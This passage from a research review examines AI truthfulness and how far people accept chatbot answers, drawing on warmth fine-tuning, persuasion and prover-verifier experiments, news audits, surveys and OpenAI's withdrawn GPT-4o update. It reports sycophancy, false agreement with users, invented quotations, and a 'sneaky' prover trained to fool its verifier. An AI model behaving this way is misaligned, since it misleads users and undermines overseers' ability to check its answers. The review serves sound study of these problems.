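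The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 percentage points, and Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) write in a press release that warmer chatbots are "up to 30% less accurate". These figures exceed the average for any of the four tests, so they presumably come from the worst combinations of model and message. The average of 7.4 points is a better summary.

Several controls suggest that warmth itself is responsible:

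- *General ability.* The warm models did about as well as before on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on one of them. They also refused harmful requests about as often.
- *Length.* Warm replies were shorter, but adjusting for this only reduced the average effect from 7.4 points to 7.0.
- *Cold training.* Three of the models also learned from replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower.
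- *Prompting.* Telling a model to be warm, without any training, produced similar but smaller and less consistent losses.

Cold training is the most useful of these controls. It used the same conversations and method as warm training but didn't make the models less accurate, so retraining alone doesn't explain the warm models' lower accuracy. But Ibrahim and colleagues concede that warm and cold replies may differ in ways other than warmth.

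GPT-4o had instructions to preserve the facts, so the training data didn't openly teach the models to be less accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting each other, and that a model trained on human text learns both habits together. If so, the trade-off comes from the data and isn't inherent in being kind. Good doctors and therapists regularly contradict people warmly. Ibrahim and colleagues propose training on examples of warm disagreement, or rewarding warmth and accuracy together, but they haven't tested either. They also don't claim that every way of making a model warmer would have the same effect, and commercial developers may use more careful methods. Still, the risk extends beyond the laboratory, since OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too agreeable.

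The experiment measured truthfulness and perceived warmth, but not whether people accepted the answers. But when a warm model agrees with a user that the Earth is flat, the user already believes the error. Warmth may therefore add errors where users are least likely to reject them.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured persuasion and accuracy in the same conversations. In experiments with 76,977 people in the UK, 19 models tried to change participants' minds, each time on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The effect of a conversation is the difference in final ratings between people who had one and a control group who had no such conversation. A model with web search then rated the accuracy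 of 466,769 claims that the chatbots had made. It rated 81% of them as accurate, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

The table shows what happened when the researchers changed how a chatbot worked.

| Change | Persuasion (points) | Accurate claims (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A reward model picks the most persuasive of at least 12 replies (Llama models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
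| Training on past persuasive conversations (Llama models) | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| A March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of an August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| A prompt to argue with facts and evidence | +2.3 | −10 to −16 in the most persuasive models |

Like RLHF, the first method uses a reward model that predicts people's reactions, but it only chooses among finished replies and doesn't retrain the chatbot. The method had less effect on commercial models, perhaps because their replies vary less.

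The last row shows that asking for facts made the chatbots less accurate, likely because they made more claims. With this prompt, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 with other prompts, and its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. Across the eight prompts the researchers tried, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people worry about, added only about 0.4 points.

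False claims therefore seem to be a by-product of making many claims, not the reason that people changed their minds. Once Hackenburg and colleagues accounted for the total number of claims, they found no evidence that more inaccurate claims made a chatbot more persuasive. In another test, a Llama model told to make up information was no more persuasive than it was with the ordinary prompt for facts. That test is weak, though, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, probably too little to visibly affect persuasion.

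Among models that the researchers had trained in the same way, the larger ones were more accurate and also more persuasive, by 1.8 points for each tenfold increase in computing power. This is the clearest evidence that persuasion doesn't require falsehood. Training on persuasive conversations raised accuracy without significantly changing persuasion. Accuracy fell when the methods selected for persuasion or for a large number of claims without penalizing errors.

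Accuracy can still fall sharply when persuasion is the main goal. In the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and method, chatbots made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0% across all conditions. That is more than six inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one. The chatbots also made about three times as many accurate claims, which helps to explain why these conversations were persuasive.

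These results don't show how many of the false claims people believed. Participants rated their agreement with a policy, and someone can come to support it while doubting a particular statistic. Political issues may also be unusually easy to argue honestly, because there are true facts on both sides. A persuader defending a false conclusion may need false claims, as the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues suggest.

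### Training for answers that people can check

Rewarding approval alone makes wrong answers more convincing, but a model rewarded only for correctness can become hard to follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics, rewarding only right answers. It became good at the problems, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible. As training went on, people given 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate.

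What they wanted was a model whose right solutions convince a checker and whose wrong ones don't. They call the first property *completeness* and the second *soundness*. In the terms used for human readers, completeness means that H, the share of true answers accepted, is 100%, and soundness means that F, the share of false answers accepted, is zero. Soundness must hold even if a model as capable as the one giving the answers is trying to fool the checker. Neither people nor models meet this standard perfectly, so the aim is to get closer to it. The training works as a game:

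1. A small model, the *verifier*, learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones.
2. A much larger model, the *prover*, practises two roles. In the helpful role, it earns the most for solutions that are right and convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns the most for solutions that are wrong and convince the verifier.
3. The researchers train a new verifier on a mixture that includes the prover's latest solutions, and the game starts again.

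Over successive rounds, the prover needed more training to find wrong solutions that fooled the verifier. In its helpful role, it solved more problems, and people checked its solutions faster and more accurately. No person took part in the training, so solutions that a small model could check were also easier for people to check. People also seemed to find the solutions meant to fool the verifier harder to judge in later rounds, but that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

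Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier, whether or not the prover's answer was right. This could push the prover's accuracy below 20% when the verifier had used about a thousandth of the prover's computing power, until several rounds of the game made the verifier harder to fool. As in the corrected reading experiment, the damage from seeking approval depended on how well the judge could detect errors.

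The model trained with the game solved fewer problems than the one trained only for correctness, a gap called the *legibility tax*. It still solved substantially more than it had at the start, and people could check its helpful solutions as well as they could check the original model's. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes to avoid the tax by splitting the work between two models. The solver is trained only for correctness, and the translator rewrites its solution in a form that a weaker model can check. The paper proves that this game is at equilibrium (where no player gains by changing strategy) exactly when the translations are checkable and faithful to the original solution. The tax may therefore also be avoidable, although a proof about equilibria doesn't guarantee that training will reach one.

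Both the prover and the verifier in the original game learned from problems with known answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this the easier case and leave training without such answers to future work. Grade-school mathematics also suits the method unusually well because each step of a solution is written out. A claim about a drug's side effects may be clear but impossible to check without another source.

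## Surveys, user votes and records of deployed systems

In an experiment, researchers know which answers are false because they chose or wrote them, and they can watch what people do with those answers. Outside experiments, one group usually checks whether AI answers are true while a different group says how much it trusts them. The table shows what each main kind of evidence measures.

| Evidence | Measure of truth | Measure of acceptance | Both on the same answers? |
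| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Audits | Journalists rate each answer | None | No |
| Surveys and interviews | None | What people say they trust and check | No |
| Votes between two answers | Usually none | Which answer the user prefers | Partly, in one study |
| Feedback on a released model | Separate tests, if any | Thumbs up or down, and usage | No |
| Published errors | Someone checks after publication | A professional published the answer | Yes, but only for false answers that someone accepted |

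### The audit behind the "45%" figure

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is a large audit of how chatbots answer questions about the news. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters from 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. The questions came from real searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Journalists then rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them.

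They rated each answer on accuracy, sourcing, separation of opinion from fact, added opinion, and context. An issue was "significant" if it materially affected that aspect of the answer. For accuracy, this meant an error that could materially mislead the reader. For sourcing, it included claims that the cited page didn't support and answers with no sources. The 45% figure is the share of answers with at least one significant issue of any kind.

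The table breaks this down. The last column, calculated from the audit's counts, covers factual errors but not misquotations.

| | Any significant issue | Sourcing | Facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |
| All four | 45% | 31% | 17% |

Gemini had significant issues far more often than any other assistant, but significant factual issues least often. Without Gemini, the share of answers with a significant issue would fall from 45% to about 34%. Including misquotations raises the overall rate of significant accuracy problems from 17% to 20%. The 20% figure is the audit's best measure of how often an answer was seriously wrong.

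Some press coverage missed this distinction. Journalism.co.uk used the headline *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*. That is a misreading of the 45% figure, but the headline is still roughly true, because 48% of the answers had at least a minor factual inaccuracy. In *Largest Study Of Its Kind Finds AI Assistants Get The News Wrong*, Charles asked the AI assistant Grok whether assistants get the news wrong 45% of the time, and Grok replied that the claim was accurate.

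The audit has some limits as a measure of truth. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible, which few ordinary users would add. The journalists also worked for organizations that compete with chatbots for readers and want governments to regulate chatbots, although the organizations checked every significant issue for evidence.

The audit didn't measure acceptance, so it doesn't show how many users would have believed the errors it found. Its foreword mentions a separate BBC survey in which just over a third of UK adults said they completely trusted AI to produce accurate summaries, but the respondents weren't judging the audited answers. Some errors would have been easy to catch, such as Copilot naming Francis as the current pope in the same answer that gave the date of his death. Others would have been harder, such as Perplexity's claim that Czech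 law prohibits surrogacy, when Czech law doesn't regulate it.

The BBC had run a smaller audit in December 2024, so its own results allow a rough comparison. The share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%, and the share with a significant accuracy problem fell from 31% to 25%. The fall in accuracy problems could be due to chance, since the first round had only 362 answers and the second 237. The BBC also switched some assistants from paid to free versions between the rounds.

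The study does not seem to have been repeated in full. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* says that the EBU and its members were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cites the October 2025 figures. Those figures cover models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since overtaken.

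### What people say about trust

Trust surveys give very different results depending on the question. The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, surveys news readers in dozens of countries every year. Its 2026 report found that 20% of people trust news from AI chatbots, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*. In the UK the figure was only 6%, according to Press Gazette, a trade magazine for journalists. Yet less than a year earlier, the BBC survey found that just over a third of UK adults *completely* trusted AI summaries. People may well feel differently about "news from a chatbot" and "a summary of information", but neither figure measures how much the British trust AI in general.

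In the 2026 report, 44% of people who get news from chatbots trust news from them, compared with 17% of people who don't. This could be because experience builds trust or because people who already trust chatbots choose to use them. Only 10% of people use chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, so the 20% average for trust mostly reflects the opinions of people who don't get news from them.

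The Reuters Institute's *Gen AI and News Report 2025* found that, across six countries, half of the people who see AI answers in search engines trust them. Ofcom's *One in five Brits using AI to keep up with news* reports that 56% of UK adults trust a news story written by AI less than one written by a person. Because this is a comparison, someone could trust AI less than a person and still believe nearly everything an AI writes.

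None of these surveys measured whether the answers people trusted were true, so they don't show whether a 44% trust level is too high or too low for a given chatbot.

### What people say about checking

Asking people whether they click on sources gets closer to their behaviour than asking about trust, but it still relies on what they say they do. Press Gazette reports that 42% of people who use chatbots for news say they always or often click through to original sources. The Decoder gives the figure as 4%, but that is a share of everyone surveyed, including the large majority who don't use chatbots for news. The two figures are consistent, because 10% of people use chatbots for news and 42% of that is about 4%. The Decoder's list of key points puts the 4% next to the 44% of users who trust chatbot news, which makes it look as if almost no users check.

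Other surveys give lower figures. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, about a third of people who see AI search answers said they consistently click through to the sources, while 28% said they rarely or never do. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that one in four ChatGPT users say they click through.

Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, for their qualitative study *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*. Of the 187 who used LLMs, 38% said they always verify the answers, 51% selectively and 11% never. But some of those who claimed to check everything also admitted relying on AI summaries without checking them, so such self-reports need caution. The researchers recruited people through their university, LinkedIn and e-mail, so the percentages may not apply more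 widely. They also cite a survey by the consultancy EY in which only 27% of users in Germany verified AI content.

Many participants said that how much they check depends on what is at stake. One trusted answers completely when a mistake wouldn't matter, but only 70–80% when the answer had to be right. It is sensible for readers to raise their threshold for accepting an answer when more depends on it, even though the answer is no less likely to be true.

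In Ryser and colleagues' survey, 68% of the users said they had experienced hallucinations, and 14% weren't sure. These figures don't measure how often people accept false answers, because people can report only the errors they noticed. Someone who had believed every false answer would honestly report none. Two participants apparently lost trust during the survey, when it showed them an example. Ryser and colleagues did not have chat logs, but they suggest comparing such logs with what people say.

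### Knowing that chatbots make mistakes

Many people use chatbots that they know are unreliable. CJR's *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026) describes two interview studies about news, one with 20 people by researchers at Northwestern University and one with 53 people by the Center for News, Technology, and Innovation (CNTI). All 20 people in the Northwestern study preferred asking an AI to going directly to a news publisher. They knew the answers weren't perfect but thought the convenience was worth it, and they still turned to established outlets for important stories.

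That can be a reasonable trade, for the same reason it can be reasonable to follow an adviser who is usually right. But a reader who knows that 10% of answers are wrong still doesn't know which ones. Some people in the Northwestern study looked for a familiar name among the citations, such as CNN or the *New York Times*, often without opening the link. They reasoned that if they could trust CNN, they could trust an answer that cited it. This works only if the cited article supports the answer, and sourcing was the most common significant problem in the EBU and BBC audit.

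These interviews help explain how people think, but there are too few of them to show how common each habit is. They also didn't test participants on answers that the researchers had checked.

### How votes become rankings

Some public websites rank AI models by asking users to compare their answers. On LMArena, previously called Chatbot Arena, a user types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. LMArena fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes, which gives the AI models the scores that make the recorded votes most likely. The formula is the same as a reward model's, so the gap between two AI models' scores, a − b, determines the predicted chance that A beats B.

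If model A wins 60% of its votes against B, and B wins 60% against C, the odds are 1.5 to 1 in both cases. The formula multiplies them, which gives A odds of 2.25 to 1 against C, or a 69% chance of winning. A site can therefore rank two models that were never compared directly, using only votes and no answer key.

Users may vote for an answer because it is longer or better formatted, so researchers can adjust for style. They add a term to the formula for each style feature, which turns a − b into

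a − b + βx

where x is the difference in, say, length between the two answers, and β is how strongly that difference goes with winning votes. The adjusted scores a and b estimate how the models would compare if their answers were equally long.

Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, applied this method to votes between models that can search the web. The β for length was 0.334, which means that if two models were otherwise equal, an answer one unit longer (on the study's normalized scale) would win 58% of the time. Length mattered less for questions that asked for a fact (β = 0.156).

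Adjusting user votes for style doesn't make them a measure of truthfulness. A longer answer may win because it contains a necessary warning, in which case the adjustment wrongly lowers the model's score. Features that nobody measured, such as a confident tone, still affect the ranking. Even a perfect adjustment would only measure which answer people prefer for its content, and people can prefer false content.

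### Votes for citations that don't support the claim

Search Arena collected 12,652 votes from people asking their own questions over seven weeks in 2025. Answers with more citations tended to win. To find out whether citation quality mattered, Miroyan and colleagues used a language model to split the answers in about 800 conversations into claims, each with its citation. They then used the model to classify each cited page as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it.

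Answers with more supporting citations tended to win more votes (β = 0.29), and the association was almost as strong for irrelevant citations (β = 0.27). An answer with one more unit of either kind would win about 57% of votes against an otherwise equal answer. Contradicting citations had no significant effect. These results suggest that voters respond to the presence of citations and seldom check them, which fits what people said in the Northwestern interviews.

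Miroyan and colleagues stress that these are correlations. An answer with many irrelevant citations may also contain more useful detail, and people may have voted for that detail. The claims with irrelevant citations may also have been true, since the model checked them only against the cited page.

Another part of the study suggests that votes do respond to substance. Miroyan and colleagues compared a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could search the web with one that couldn't, on a site where users didn't expect web search. They switched off citations so they couldn't sway the votes. On factual questions, users still preferred the version with search (p = 0.012). Its answers were probably more accurate, but they also tended to have more precise names, dates and figures, which can be convincing whether or not they are right.

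### The GPT-4o update that users liked

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. By 28 April it was withdrawing the update because the model had become too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

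OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own.

Before the release, OpenAI had several kinds of evidence:

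- Its standard tests, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding and chat, generally looked good.
- In a trial with a small number of users (an A/B test, which compares two versions), people seemed to like the new model.
- Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off.
- No test before release specifically tracked sycophancy.

OpenAI followed the user feedback and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It has since promised to block a release over problems such as hallucination or deception even when A/B tests look good.

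This is a rare public account of a company relying on approval and regretting it. It fits the training experiments in which rewarding approval failed to improve correctness, but it is weaker evidence. OpenAI changed several things at once, so the effect of the thumbs-up signal alone is unknown. It also published no figures for how often the updated model's answers were true or how often users believed them. A model can flatter people without stating anything false, and the updated model's good results on standard tests suggest that its factual accuracy may not have changed much.

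User feedback was of some use here too. OpenAI says it monitored early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, for two days after the release and then concluded that something was wrong. It doesn't explain which signals revealed the problem or why the trial had missed it.

### Invented quotations in print

When a professional publishes an AI's false answer as fact, that is good evidence that they accepted it. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* gives two examples. The *New York Times* found several made-up or misattributed quotations in *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI reshapes reality. Benj Edwards, a reporter who covered AI, lost his job after he published quotations that an AI had invented.

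Both cases involve people who wrote about AI, so knowing the subject evidently doesn't prevent this kind of mistake. But we can't tell from them how often it happens. Nobody counted the invented quotations that writers caught and deleted, or the ones that are still in print because no reader has checked them. The same few cases would make the news whether journalists caught 99 of every 100 invented quotations, or caught only half and readers noticed hardly any of the rest.

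The EBU and BBC audit gives some idea of how often a writer could come across a false quotation. Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12% had a significant problem with the quotation. Asked about a strike by refuse workers in Birmingham, Perplexity gave quotations from the union and the city council that the journalists couldn't find in the cited articles or anywhere else. The audit measures how often chatbots supply false quotations, and the two published cases show that some people accept them. Measuring how often that happens would require tracking the same quotations from chatbot answers to published text.

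### The missing measurement

The most useful study would independently check the answers people received to their own questions and record what each person did with the answer. This would give a false acceptance rate for ordinary use, which neither an audit nor a survey can provide.

Such a study would need many answers. If 5% of a chatbot's answers were false, a random sample of 2,000 would contain only about 100 false ones. A false acceptance rate of 50% measured on those 100 would have a margin of error of about ±10 percentage points. The checkers would also have to judge the answers without seeing users' reactions, so that a user's satisfaction couldn't influence the verdict.

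Recording acceptance is harder. A company can see that a user said thanks or stopped asking, but someone who stops asking may have believed the answer, given up or looked elsewhere. Users often decide whether to follow an answer after they leave the chat, for example at a pharmacy, so the chat log doesn't record the decision. A company could ask a random sample of users whether they believed an answer and contact them later to find out what they did, although being asked might make them more careful.

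Search Arena comes close to measuring both truthfulness and user acceptance. It has real questions, votes from the people who asked them, and a check on some of the answers they voted on. But the check covered whether citations supported the claims, not whether the claims were true, and the votes recorded preferences rather than beliefs. Miroyan and colleagues themselves propose adding measures of factual accuracy and comparing them with the votes.

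The data are public, so other researchers could do this now. About 19% of the questions ask for a fact, which would give about 2,400 votes if people voted on these as often as on other questions. Fact-checkers could pick out the pairs in which one answer was true and the other false. The share of votes for the true answer would then work like the AUC for readers' confidence, with 50% meaning that truth made no difference to the vote. This share would show how far a ranking based on votes also ranks models by truth, but not whether people believed the answers they voted for.
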